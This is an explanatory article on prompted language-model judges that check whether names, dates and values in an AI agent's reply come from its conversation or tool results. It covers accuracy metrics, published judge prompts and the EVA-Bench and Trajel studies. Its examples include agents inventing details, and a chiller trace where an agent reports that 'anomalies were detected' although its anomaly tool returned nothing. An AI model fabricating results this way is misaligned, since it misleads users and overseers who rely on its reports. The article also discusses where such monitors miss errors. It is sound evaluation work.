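# Using a prompted language model to check whether names, times and places in a response come from the conversation or tool results

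## What a provenance judge checks and how its accuracy is measured

A provenance judge is a language model prompted to check where the details in another model's response come from. It compares the response with the material the other model worked from and decides whether each name, place, date, time or number has a source there. Developers use these judges on assistants that answer from a conversation and the output of software tools, such as booking agents and customer-service bots. These assistants sometimes add a street or a price that appears in neither. Such additions usually read as smoothly as the text around them, and a busy system writes more responses than a team can read, so developers use a second model to check them.

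An entity is a name, place, date, time, number or identifier in a response. The record is everything the responding model received: the developer's system instructions, the user's messages and the tool results. An entity's provenance is the part of the record it comes from, if there is one. An entity is grounded if it appears in the record, or a reader can derive it from the record, in the same role that the response gives it. Otherwise it is ungrounded.

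### A restaurant booking, detail by detail

In an invented exchange, the system instructions give the date as Tuesday 9 June 2026, and a user asks for a table "this Friday". The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns "Luigi's, 2026-06-12T19:30". The assistant then replies, "Luigi's on King Street, 7:30 pm, Friday 12 June".

| Detail in the reply | What the record holds | Relation |
|---|---|---|
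| Luigi's | "Luigi's" | verbatim |
| 7:30 pm | "19:30" | reformatted |
| 12 June | "2026-06-12" | reformatted |
| Friday, as the weekday of 12 June | Tuesday 9 June, three days earlier | derived |
| King Street | nothing | absent |

A derived entity is one that the record does not contain word for word but that a reader can work out from it. How much the reader must work out depends on the record. If the tool had returned only "Luigi's, 19:30", the judge would have to derive all of "12 June" by counting three days forward from Tuesday the 9th, which it could not do without the system instructions.

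An entity can also be ungrounded even though its words appear in the record. Suppose the reply had said "Friday 9 June". A text search would find "9 June" in the record, but as today's date, and nothing there supports it as the date of the booking.

King Street is a simple example of an absent detail. Luigi's may well be on King Street, and the model may have learned that in training. If so, a fact-checker with a map should pass the detail, but a provenance judge should still flag it because it doesn't come from the conversation or tool results.

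### Provenance and truth

Research papers often conflate these two questions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness, which is consistency with the source provided, from factuality. It notes that some researchers measure factuality against knowledge of the world, while others measure it against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. A paper with "factuality" in its title may therefore have measured either.

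Entities in a news summary can be true even when they are absent from the article. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries written by the model BART. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and its summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. Of all the entities, 67.7% were grounded in the article, 15.5% were absent from it but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to prove or disprove with a web search. The remaining 1.9% misused something in the article, such as a number that belonged to a different event. Slightly more than half of the absent entities were therefore true. A judge that relied on its own knowledge of the world would have passed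 most of these, and each pass would have been an error because the entity did not come from the article.

People can apply the distinction consistently. The annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on 800 of the entities. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters.

### Matching names and training classifiers

Before anyone prompted a language model for this work, the usual method was to extract the names from a text and look for them in the source. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, ran a standard name-recognition tool over each summary and computed a score they called precision-source:

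precision-source = (entities in the summary with a match in the source) ÷ (all entities in the summary)

Nan and colleagues counted a name as matched if any part of it matched, except stop words such as "the", so "Obama" would match "Barack Obama". In the restaurant case, this rule is too lenient, because "King Street" would match a record that mentioned any other street. They also left out dates, times and numerals, which a booking depends on, because the written forms of these vary too much for matching.

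Simple matching detects absence well. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a check for word overlap with the article classified entities as grounded or absent with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for their own trained method. The same check was less accurate at judging whether entities were true, at 81.3% compared with 90.9%. However, the experiments excluded entities that misused something in the article. A word-overlap check passes such entities by construction. Developers still use exact matching, either before a judge or instead of one.

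The other approach was to train an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes an early model for this purpose. It compared each sentence of a summary with the whole source document, because the support for one sentence may be spread over several source sentences. It was built mainly to catch wrong entity names, numbers and pronouns.

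These classifiers sometimes do as well as a prompted judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave a small entailment model the source and had it link each claim to its evidence. On text that stays close to its source, the model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a prompted language model, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. On summaries that paraphrased their source, it did little better than guessing. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested judges of factual correctness by adding progressively more errors to answers. Prompted judges' scores generally tracked the errors less closely than those of other methods, including one in which a language model splits the answer into sentences and an entailment classifier rates them. A prompted judge is mainly useful for details that have been paraphrased, reformatted or derived, where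 a rule or a small classifier has little evidence to use.

### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt has to specify which record the judge receives, what unit it judges, how much inference it may allow, which labels it can give, and what output format it uses.

A judge's accuracy depends most on the record it is given. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, varying only what each was given. On a set of already labeled claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, and guessing gives 0.5. The cheapest way to improve a judge is therefore to check what it receives. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard templates have no place for the system prompt, the policy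 or the tools. In the booking example, a judge without the tool result would have to treat "Luigi's" and "7:30 pm" as invented.

Irrelevant text in the record can make a judge miss more errors. When Kumar and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to the true source, the judge's recall, the share of errors it finds, fell by 2 to 5 points. Giving it only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall it had with the full source. Shortening the record this way can cut costs, but it is risky for provenance checks because the judge cannot confirm that a name such as King Street is missing from the part it was not given.

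A judge can label the whole response, a single claim or a span, which is the exact stretch of text at fault. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for factual accuracy, labels a whole response "not accurate" if it contains even one ungrounded claim. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to check a text against a Wikipedia article, mark the spans with errors and assign each an error type. The "entity" type covers only incorrect entities, and the prompt's example places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, so a street name that is true but has no source does not fit. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the model describes each inconsistency in words, either directly or after splitting the text into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves.

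Splitting an answer into separate claims sometimes makes a judge more accurate. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave the same judges the same inputs and changed only whether they were told to check the answer claim by claim or rate it as a whole. Where the bad answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, the claim-by-claim judges did at least as well in all four models (97.5% against 94.5% accuracy in Sonnet-4.6). On the two datasets whose labels penalised incomplete answers, they were less accurate, by 7 to 16 points on one and 2 to 7 on the other, because listing what an answer contains does not show what it leaves out. A provenance judge does not check for omissions, so the misconception test is closer to its task. The match is imperfect because a misconception contradicts the reference, while King Street only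 adds something to it.

The rule for inference determines whether the judge accepts entities that are derived from the record rather than copied from it. A judge that requires the exact words will flag "Friday 12 June" if the record has only "this Friday" and today's date, while one that accepts anything plausible may accept King Street. Yes-or-no labels hide uncertainty, because the judge must mark each doubtful case as either supported or unsupported. The meaning of a flag also depends on how the labels are defined. One prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination, so King Street would fail. Another requires a contradiction or a verifiably false detail, so King Street could pass.

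The output format can change the judge's verdicts. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported, false positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. For provenance, it works better to require a citation for each entity the judge passes, because an entity that is absent from the source has no sentence to cite.

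### Two published prompts

Developers settled these points differently in two prompts from 2026. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of paired synthetic conversations, with one planted flaw in each pair, and used a grounding prompt to make sure that nothing else was wrong. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that call software tools and search documents, and used a groundedness prompt to compare the agent's final answer with what the tools returned.

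| Part | RankJudge | VAKRA |
|---|---|---|
| Record | a reference document | a document slot, holding the tool responses |
| Unit | each factual claim, one to five per turn | the whole response, by way of its claims |
| Inference | reasonable inference counts as grounded | trivial inference is grounded; non-trivial inference is partial |
| Labels | true, false | yes, partial, no, unsure |
| Output | JSON, a structured format, with a label per claim | a label and a very short explanation |

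If the assistant had written "Luigi's, an Italian restaurant", the name would suggest the cuisine, but the record would not confirm it. Under the RankJudge prompt, the judge must classify the description as either a reasonable inference, which passes, or an "unsupported extrapolation", which fails. Under the VAKRA prompt, it can answer "partial", so that such cases are not recorded as "yes" and a person can review them separately. This still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as trivial.

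Naik and colleagues also instruct the judge that a response isn't grounded just because a keyword appears in the document, which is the right instruction for "Friday 9 June". They also tell it to treat a claim that rephrases the document as grounded even if the claim contradicts other parts of the document. This rule suits provenance less well. If the user had asked for 8 pm, the tool had booked 7:30, and a developer had put the whole conversation into the document slot, a reply that confirmed 8 pm could pass.

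Both prompts would need changes to serve as provenance judges. Neither has a separate slot for system instructions or user messages, so a name that only the user supplied would look ungrounded. RankJudge's limit of five claims per turn could leave some entities in a dense reply unchecked, and a program cannot determine from VAKRA's single label which entity failed.

Tang and colleagues report that their grounding check, run with gpt-5.5, removed 210 of the 1,031 conversation pairs that reached it. They later audited 120 pairs by hand, but drew these only from the pairs that had survived. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 210 the check removed wrongly. Measuring that requires comparing the judge's decisions with human labels on everything it reads, including the pairs it removes.

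### Counting a judge's errors

In a hypothetical batch of 200 entities, a human annotator finds 20 ungrounded. The judge flags 18 of those 20, as well as 9 of the 180 grounded entities.

| | Annotator: ungrounded | Annotator: grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Judge passes | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 9 are false positives, grounded items that the judge flags. The 2 are false negatives, ungrounded items that it passes. Four rates follow from the table:

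- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 18 ÷ 27 = 67%
- Recall = correct flags ÷ all ungrounded entities = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%
- False-positive rate = wrong flags ÷ all grounded entities = 9 ÷ 180 = 5%
- Raw agreement = matching verdicts ÷ all entities = (18 + 171) ÷ 200 = 94.5%

If 20 of 200 entities are ungrounded, a judge that catches 18 of them and has a false-positive rate of 5% will also wrongly flag 9 of the 180 grounded entities. A third of its flags are then wrong, because the 5% error rate applies to nine times as many entities as there are ungrounded ones. Precision falls further as the responding model improves, because a smaller share of its entities is ungrounded. With 20 ungrounded entities in 2,000, the same judge would raise 18 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to 15%.

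A judge's error rate per entity has to be converted before it can describe whole responses. If a response contains ten grounded entities and the judge wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Raw agreement has the opposite fault and flatters the judge. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the annotator on 180 of the 200 entities, which is 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to its own rate of flagging:

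κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 13.5% of entities and the annotator 10%, so by chance both would flag 0.135 × 0.10 = 0.0135 of them and both would pass 0.865 × 0.90 = 0.7785. The sum is pₑ = 0.792, which gives κ = (0.945 − 0.792) ÷ (1 − 0.792), about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level, which is the score of the judge that never flags.

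Published figures show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. *DocScope* (2026) compared judges with human labels on the factual consistency of answers about long documents. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all had an accuracy of about 0.91 and a kappa between 0.77 and 0.79. GPT-5.5 had the lowest accuracy of the three and the highest kappa. Naik and colleagues report a more extreme case between human annotators, who agreed 95% of the time on whether the study's generated test questions were faithful to the component questions, with a kappa of −0.023. Figures like these can arise when nearly every item gets the same rating, because chance alone then accounts for almost all the agreement.

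Kappa also depends on the share of ungrounded entities. In the batch of 2,000 it would fall to about 0.25, even with recall and false-positive rate unchanged. Partly for such reasons, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy or the equivalent Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. For the invented judge, J is 0.85 and balanced accuracy is 0.925, whatever the share of ungrounded entities. Most of the judge's flags could still be wrong despite these high figures, so precision on realistic data is needed as well.

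The choice of measure can decide which judge a team adopts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares judges and prompts on 320 responses with human ratings, about four fifths of them grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but its published rates imply that it caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 with a revised prompt had an accuracy of 71.6% and caught 46 of the 68, but wrongly flagged 69 of the 252 grounded ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses GPT-5 as one of its two judges, chosen by a score that gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight. In its table, "grounded" is the positive class, so the precision and recall columns describe the responses a judge passes. Before comparing these figures with another paper's, a reader has to check which class that paper treats as positive.

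The precision of all these numbers also depends on how many items people labelled. Bolboacă (2019), in the statistical review *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, advises reporting kappa with a 95% confidence interval and interpreting its lower end. She also lists independence of the items among kappa's assumptions. Entities from one reply can violate this assumption, because a judge that misreads today's date will probably get both the weekday and the date of the booking wrong. In the invented batch, the 90% recall is based on only 20 ungrounded entities, so its 95% interval would run from roughly 70% to 97% even if they were independent.

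## A voice-agent judge that matched human annotators: EVA-Bench

EVA-Bench is a benchmark for voice agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for people over the phone. One of its scores comes from a faithfulness judge, a prompted language model that compares what the agent said and did with its instructions, the company's policies, the tool results and the caller's words. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) published the judge's full prompt and compared its ratings with those of linguists at their employer, the business-software company ServiceNow. The judge agreed with the linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other. The ratings cover more than names, times and places, so this result only partly supports using a judge to check where those details come from.

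### The simulated calls

An AI system plays each caller and speaks to the agent over live audio. The caller has a goal, a personality and a decision tree that settles in advance which offers it will accept. The 213 scenarios consist of 50 calls to an airline, 83 to a healthcare employer's personnel desk and 80 to an IT help desk. Callers have to give confirmation codes, licence numbers and employee IDs, which the agent uses to call tools that read or change a database. ServiceNow's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026), which introduced the project, reports that a single misheard character can make authentication fail and end the call.

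Bogavelli and colleagues ran 12 agents through every scenario five times, which gave 1,065 conversations per agent. A program compares the final database with the expected one to decide whether the agent completed the task. This check can't detect a false statement that left the database unchanged, such as a fee that no tool returned. The faithfulness judge compares spoken claims with the tool evidence for them. According to *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, the related benchmarks τ²-bench and τ-Voice never make this comparison.

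### What the judge reads and rates

The judge is Claude Opus 4.6. It receives the whole conversation with the tool calls and results in place, the agent's instructions, the list of available tools, and the current date and time. With this record, it could work out "Friday 12 June" in the restaurant example. It looks for five types of problem:

| Type | Example | Concerns provenance? |
|---|---|---|
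| Fabricated tool parameter | a confirmation number that neither the caller nor a tool supplied | yes |
| Misrepresented tool result | a departure time that differs from the one returned | yes |
| Hallucination | a gate number with no source anywhere | yes |
| Policy violation | a cancellation without the required confirmation | mostly no |
| Failure to disambiguate | acting on one of two dates the caller gave | mostly no |

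King Street would count as a hallucination, and "Friday 9 June" as a misrepresented tool result. If the assistant had invented a phone number and sent it to the booking tool, the judge should flag a fabricated parameter even if the number never appeared in the reply, so it has to check tool calls as well as replies.

The judge rates each of the five types of problem from 1 to 3, where 1 is a problem with major impact on the user, 2 is a minor or ambiguous one and 3 is no problem. The conversation gets the lowest of the five ratings and passes with a 2 or a 3. An invented value gets a 1 if it went into a tool that changes data, even if the call succeeded. It gets a 2 if it went into a search that failed harmlessly, so a conversation can pass with an ungrounded entity in it. A team that wants to count ungrounded entities would need the judge's flags for each type, and even these record only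 that a type of problem occurred somewhere in the conversation.

### Rules about what not to flag

For each type, Bogavelli and colleagues list cases that the judge should flag and cases that it should leave alone. Most of the exemptions protect details that a careless judge would treat as invented:

| The judge should leave alone | Example | False positive it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| details computed from tool results | an arrival time worked out from departure and duration | flagging a derived entity because the value itself appears nowhere |
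| the current date and time | a date found only in the system context | flagging a date that no caller or tool mentioned |
| reformatted values | 16:40 given as 4:40 PM | flagging a change of format |
| standard mappings | "ORD" for Chicago O'Hare | flagging a code that the caller never said |
| general domain knowledge | the usual check-in window | flagging ordinary background as invention |
| hedged advice | a suggestion to verify something at the counter | treating advice as a statement of fact |
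| interrupted speech | a sentence that the caller cut off | flagging missing words as misreporting |

The rules on computed, reformatted and mapped values suit a provenance judge well, since all of these have a source in the record. The exemption for domain knowledge is a poor fit because it produces false negatives. If an agent says that check-in closes 45 minutes before departure, and that figure appears in neither the tool results nor the instructions, it is ungrounded. The EVA-Bench judge may still pass it if it is reasonable and nothing in the tool results contradicts it. King Street should still fail, because it is a specific fact about one business, but a judge that recognised the restaurant might count the street as general knowledge. The exemption for hedged advice carries a similar risk. It is meant for commonsense cautions, but the judge is also told to flag only invented information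 that the agent presents as definite, so "I think it's on King Street" might pass. A provenance prompt would work better without the domain knowledge exemption and with a narrower exemption for hedged advice.

The judge has to check all the tool responses, the caller's words, the agent's instructions, and the date and other system context before it flags a hallucination. Bogavelli and colleagues warn it not to assume that any of these sources is empty. In the airline scenarios, for example, the agent's instructions set a $12 meal voucher for a delay of two to four hours, so a judge that searched only the tool results could flag the $12 as invented.

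The judge also has to redo any arithmetic before it decides. Bogavelli and colleagues single out fare differences, where a judge might compare the extra cost the agent quoted with the total price and report an error that isn't there. They did not publish results for the prompt with individual rules removed, so the number of false positives each rule prevents is unknown.

### How the developers built the judge

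Bogavelli and colleagues developed the judge in five stages:

1. They defined the measure, its rating scale and the failures it should catch.
2. They wrote a first prompt from these definitions.
3. They assembled a development set from naturally occurring conversations and from others that they had language models write to contain particular failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rated each one. A unanimous rating became the correct answer, and a human reviewer decided the rest.
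4. They studied the cases where the models disagreed and revised unclear instructions.
5. They tested the same three models on the development set and chose the best.

Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 was 83.9% accurate on the 137 faithfulness examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.0% and GPT-5.2 70.8%. ServiceNow warns in the project's code repository that results may be less accurate if users replace the default judge with GPT-5.2.

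These accuracy figures are weaker evidence than a comparison with independent human labels. The three candidates helped write the answer key, and nobody reviewed the cases where they agreed. If all three overlooked an invented gate number, the key would list the conversation as clean. The developers had also used the same examples to improve the prompt.

### Agreement with the linguists

For the human study, Bogavelli and colleagues used 63 conversations that had played no part in writing the prompt. Seven in-house linguists took part, and two of them rated each conversation independently, with the judge's own prompt as their guidelines. The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper gives them:

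| Rating | Judge and linguist | Two linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.836 (0.729–0.915) | 0.740 (0.566–0.870) |
| Pass or fail | 0.860 (0.754–0.947) | 0.731 |

The figures for the three-point scale use a weighted kappa, which treats scores of 1 and 3 as four times as serious a disagreement as scores of 1 and 2. The judge did well by either measure, and better than the judge in Trajel, a study of industrial agents covered in the next section. But the intervals on the three-point scale overlap a good deal, so 63 conversations are too few to show that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

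Bogavelli and colleagues caution that the agreement between linguists is a practical ceiling for the judge, not a strict one. They paired the judge's rating with each linguist's rating and pooled the pairs. When two linguists disagree and the judge's rating matches one of theirs, the human comparison records a disagreement, while the judge gets one match and one mismatch. On a pass/fail scale, this happens every time the linguists disagree, because the judge's rating has to match one of the two. For example, if the linguists had agreed on 53 of the 63 conversations, their raw agreement would be 84%. If the judge had matched both linguists on those 53 and one linguist on each of the other ten, its raw agreement would be 116 out of 126 pairs, or 92%.

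Before rating each conversation, the linguists also saw the outputs of all three candidate judge models, without the models' names. Bogavelli and colleagues explain that annotators struggled to find subtle failures in long transcripts without this help, and that the linguists checked the models' reasoning against the transcript. A linguist can reject a bad flag fairly easily this way, but it is much harder to find an ungrounded detail that none of the models noticed. If both linguists missed it too, the conversation would count as agreement. The results are therefore better evidence that the judge's flags are sound than that it finds every ungrounded detail.

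EVA-Bench also measures whether the agent's audio matches its intended text. For this measure, the linguists worked without seeing any judge's output, and kappa was 0.777 between judge and linguist and 0.754 between linguists. So a judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, even when they haven't seen its answers, although listening for a wrong word is a different task from tracing a detail to its source.

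### What the agreement figure leaves out

Bogavelli and colleagues do not report agreement figures for each type of problem. The kappa of 0.836 measures agreement on overall ratings, and two raters can give the same rating for different reasons. If the judge gives a conversation a 1 for an invented fee and the linguist gives it a 1 for a skipped confirmation, the ratings still count as a match.

The result probably depends mostly on policy violations. The judge flagged at least one in 61% of the benchmark's conversations. It gave a score of 1 to 43.5% of conversations, 2 to 32.0% and 3 to 24.4%, so it found a problem in about three quarters of them. If these figures cover the same conversations, it found a problem but no policy violation in only about 15%. A judge that was fairly poor at tracing names and codes could therefore still reach a high kappa if it was good at spotting policy violations.

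The study gives some evidence that the judge isn't systematically harsher or more lenient than the linguists. Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the ratings, was 0.844, close to the kappa of 0.836. If the judge had consistently given lower ratings than the linguists, the correlation could have stayed high, but the kappa would have fallen. This comparison can't rule out a bias towards particular agents. ServiceNow notes that validating a judge against labelled data does not eliminate systematic bias, and that the risk grows when the judge and the agent come from the same provider. One of the 12 agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is made by the same company as the judge.

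One way to look for such a bias is to hide the agent's identity from the human raters and compare the results by agent. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for the language models inside voice agents, lists a check of this kind on its own judges as future work. The check would use raters who don't know which model produced each call, and would cover every language in the benchmark.

### How much the judge's ratings vary between runs

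A language model may rate the same conversation differently on a second reading. To measure this, Bogavelli and colleagues ran four of the agents through every scenario five times and had the judges rate each call three times. They fitted a statistical model that divides the variance in scores among the scenarios, the repeated calls and the judge's randomness.

The judge's randomness accounted for 5.5% to 37.5% of the variance across all the measures that use a judge. For faithfulness, it accounted for 14.0% to 20.6%, depending on the agent. Differences between repeated calls accounted for much more, 40.4% to 65.1%, because the same agent often handled the same scenario well on one call and badly on another.

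These are shares of a total, so they don't directly show how often a verdict changes. EVA-Bench rates faithfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and the standard deviation of a call's three ratings averaged between 0.03 and 0.09. If every change was a single step in one of the three runs, roughly 10% to 30% of calls changed rating. This has little effect on an average over 1,065 conversations, but it matters more if a developer uses the judge to block individual responses. In that case, running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict would help.

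Repeated runs do not reveal errors that the judge makes every time. A judge that always accepted King Street as general knowledge would have no variance on that item.

### Which record to judge a spoken system against

Speech produces at least two versions of what a caller said, the words the caller intended and the words the system recognized, whereas in a text conversation the judge and the agent can read the same words. When a name is misheard, the judge's verdict depends on which version it receives.

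Most of the agents in EVA-Bench are cascades. A speech-to-text program transcribes the caller, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech system has a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. Hybrid systems take in audio directly but write their replies as text. Bogavelli and colleagues give the judge a different record for each design:

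| System | Caller's words in the record | Agent's words in the record | A misheard code is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | speech-to-text transcript | text the model wrote | grounded |
| Hybrid | text the simulated caller meant to say | text the model wrote | ungrounded |
| Speech-to-speech | text the simulated caller meant to say | transcript of the agent's audio | ungrounded |

Suppose a caller gives her surname as Kin and the agent changes a booking under "Kim". In a cascade, the transcript has "Kim", so the name is grounded and the language model made no error. In a speech-to-speech system, the caller has the same experience, but the record has "Kin". The judge should flag "Kim" as a fabricated parameter and give the conversation a 1, because the wrong name reached a tool that changes data.

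The judge compares a cascade's response with the transcript because its language model receives only that text, not the caller's audio. A speech-to-speech model processes the audio itself, so its mishearings should count as errors. The judge therefore compares its response with the text the simulated caller was meant to say, which stands in for the audio. Because the caller's speech could differ from that text, another judge first listens to it and confirms that it conveyed the names and codes correctly.

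A cascade still has to respond to signs of a mishearing. If the transcript contains two versions of a code, or the caller has said that an earlier readback was wrong, the agent has to settle which value is correct before it changes any data. Otherwise the conversation scores a 1, even if the value matches the latest version in the transcript. Provenance judges in general could adopt this exception, because a value found in the record may conflict with another value there.

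The judge may also see errors in the agent's words that the agent didn't make. A speech-to-speech system produces no written reply, so the judge reads a transcript of its audio, which may contain transcription errors. Bogavelli and colleagues tell the judge to ignore small differences in these transcripts, such as one wrong character in a long code, unless later events show that the agent was using a wrong value. For example, GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech system, left out one digit when it read a ten-digit provider number aloud. Under this rule, the faithfulness judge should ignore the missing digit and leave it to the separate judge that listens to the audio.

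As a result, a cascade's faithfulness score can stay steady or rise even when callers get worse service. Bogavelli and colleagues reran 90 of the scenarios with a French-accented caller. For a cascade that used Cohere's transcriber and the language model Gemma-4-26B, the task-completion score fell by 0.176 while the faithfulness score rose by 0.106. Judging against the transcript probably explains part of this, since mishearings don't count against the language model. Failed calls may explain some of the rest, because an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to break a policy.

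Developers can't use this arrangement for speech-to-speech systems on real calls, because there is no written record of what a real caller meant to say. Someone would have to listen to the recording and transcribe it. A cascade always produces a transcript, but a provenance judge that sees only the transcript will pass every misheard name, so developers need to check the transcription separately.

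### The check on transcribed entities

For cascades, EVA-Bench prompts a language model to list every key entity in the simulated caller's turns and compare what the caller meant to say with what the transcriber wrote. An entity is a specific value that a program could take as input, so "December 15th" counts and "tomorrow morning" does not. For each entity, the model gives the type, the intended value, the transcribed value, a short explanation and a verdict. "A B C one two three" matches "ABC123", while "one hundred fifty" doesn't match "$115". If the agent talked over the caller, the model marks the affected entity as skipped so that it doesn't count in the score.

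Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription, hardly reflects these mistakes. One wrong character in a confirmation code barely changes the error rate of a long call, but the code no longer works. Most transcribers scored between 0.59 and 0.78 for accuracy on key entities, and only Scribe-v2.2-Realtime came close to 1.

Agents whose transcribers got more entities right also completed more tasks. The correlation across the seven cascades was 0.93, and those with entity accuracy below 70% had an average task-completion score of 0.37, compared with 0.60 for the others. Seven systems are a small sample, and the language model also matters. Two cascades used the same transcriber, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 scored 0.609 on task completion and the one with GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.465.

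*τ-Elicitation* (2026), a later benchmark on collecting entities by voice, criticises EVA-Bench and similar benchmarks for not isolating exact entity capture. EVA-Bench's transcription check partly addresses this because it judges each entity, but it doesn't count towards the main scores or apply to speech-to-speech systems. Bogavelli and colleagues also don't report how often the check agrees with human annotators.

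Its output is closer to what a provenance judge needs than the faithfulness judge's output, which has one flag per type of problem for a whole conversation. However, it starts from the entities in the source and checks whether each one was preserved, so it would miss an addition such as King Street. A provenance judge could use the same format but start from the reply, listing each entity there next to the matching value in the record, or "missing" if there is none.

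## An industrial-agent judge that missed references to absent things: Trajel

Trajel is a dataset of 225 traces, step-by-step logs of AI agents answering questions about industrial equipment. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had a prompted judge and a human reviewer look for hallucinations in each trace and sort them into five types. They report the judge's accuracy for each type, which the EVA-Bench study did not. The type closest to an ungrounded entity is the referential error, a mention of something that appears nowhere in the earlier steps. The human reviewers found referential errors in 17 traces, and the judge identified 3 of the 17.

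Badave and colleagues at IBM and Columbia University used traces from a simulated industrial site. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built the site in *AssetOpsBench* from the sensor data and maintenance records of real cooling equipment. Several agents share each task. One retrieves sensor data, one matches sensors to the ways a machine can fail, one forecasts and looks for anomalies, and one handles work orders. Another writes the final answer. Each step has a thought (the agent's reasoning), an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (what the tool returned). The traces cover 42 questions and six model configurations.

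### A chiller trace with a missing result

In one published trace, the user asks whether Chiller 6, a cooling machine at a site called MAIN, had any anomalies in its condenser water flow in the week of 27 April 2020.

| Step | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | download the chiller's sensor history for that week | the path of a saved file |
| 2 | list the sensors in the file | a list that includes condenser water flow |
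| 3 | run anomaly detection on the water flow | nothing |
| 4 | write the final answer | "Yes, anomalies were detected", with the chiller, sensor, week and site |

Every name, place and date in the answer comes from the user's question, but the finding has no source. A provenance judge that looked for each of the answer's entities in the record would pass all of them. To catch the error, it would also have to check that reported results have a source.

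A simple program could catch some errors of this kind. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a rule that marks a trace as fabricated if the agent got no tool output but its answer reports a tool result. The rule would miss the error if applied to the whole chiller trace, because the first two tools did return something. It would have to check the particular call that the answer depends on.

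### Five types of error

Badave and colleagues define a hallucination as content that doesn't fit the earlier observations, the task or the agent's role. To fit the observations, every entity, value and claim must appear in them or follow from them, which is close to the meaning of "grounded". They then divide hallucinations into five types, but the definitions in the judge's prompt differ from those in the paper:

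| Type | Definition in the paper | Definition in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | contradicts the true data | is incorrect or made up, without support in the context or data |
| Referential | mentions an entity, observation or result absent from the earlier steps | mentions an entity, system or tool that doesn't exist |
| Logical | draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises | contradicts earlier reasoning or known facts |
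| Procedural | skips, reorders or invents a required step, or claims a step that never happened | skips steps, stops early or claims success too soon |
| Scope | acts outside the agent's role | answers a different question or changes the target |

The difference matters most for referential errors. Suppose an agent mentions a sensor that is fitted to Chiller 6 but hasn't been listed by any tool. This is a referential error under the paper's definition but not under the prompt's, because the sensor exists. The judge could still flag it as a factual error, since nothing in the context supports it.

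Even the paper's definition falls short of a provenance test, because its "earlier steps" include the agents' own thoughts. If one agent invents a sensor name in step 2, the name is already present when another agent uses it in step 3. A provenance judge should not accept an agent's own thoughts as a source.

The types also overlap. Badave and colleagues classify the chiller trace as procedural and factual, but the last agent's thought refers to "the results" of an anomaly check that returned none, which also fits their definition of a referential error. Reviewers may have put other cases of missing sources under different types, so more than 17 traces probably have provenance failures.

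### Agreement on whole traces

One trace lacks a complete human label. For the other 224, the judge and the reviewers compare as follows:

| | Reviewer: hallucination | Reviewer: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 141 | 36 | 177 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 71 | 224 |

- Precision = 141 ÷ 177 = 79.7%
- Recall = 141 ÷ 153 = 92.2%
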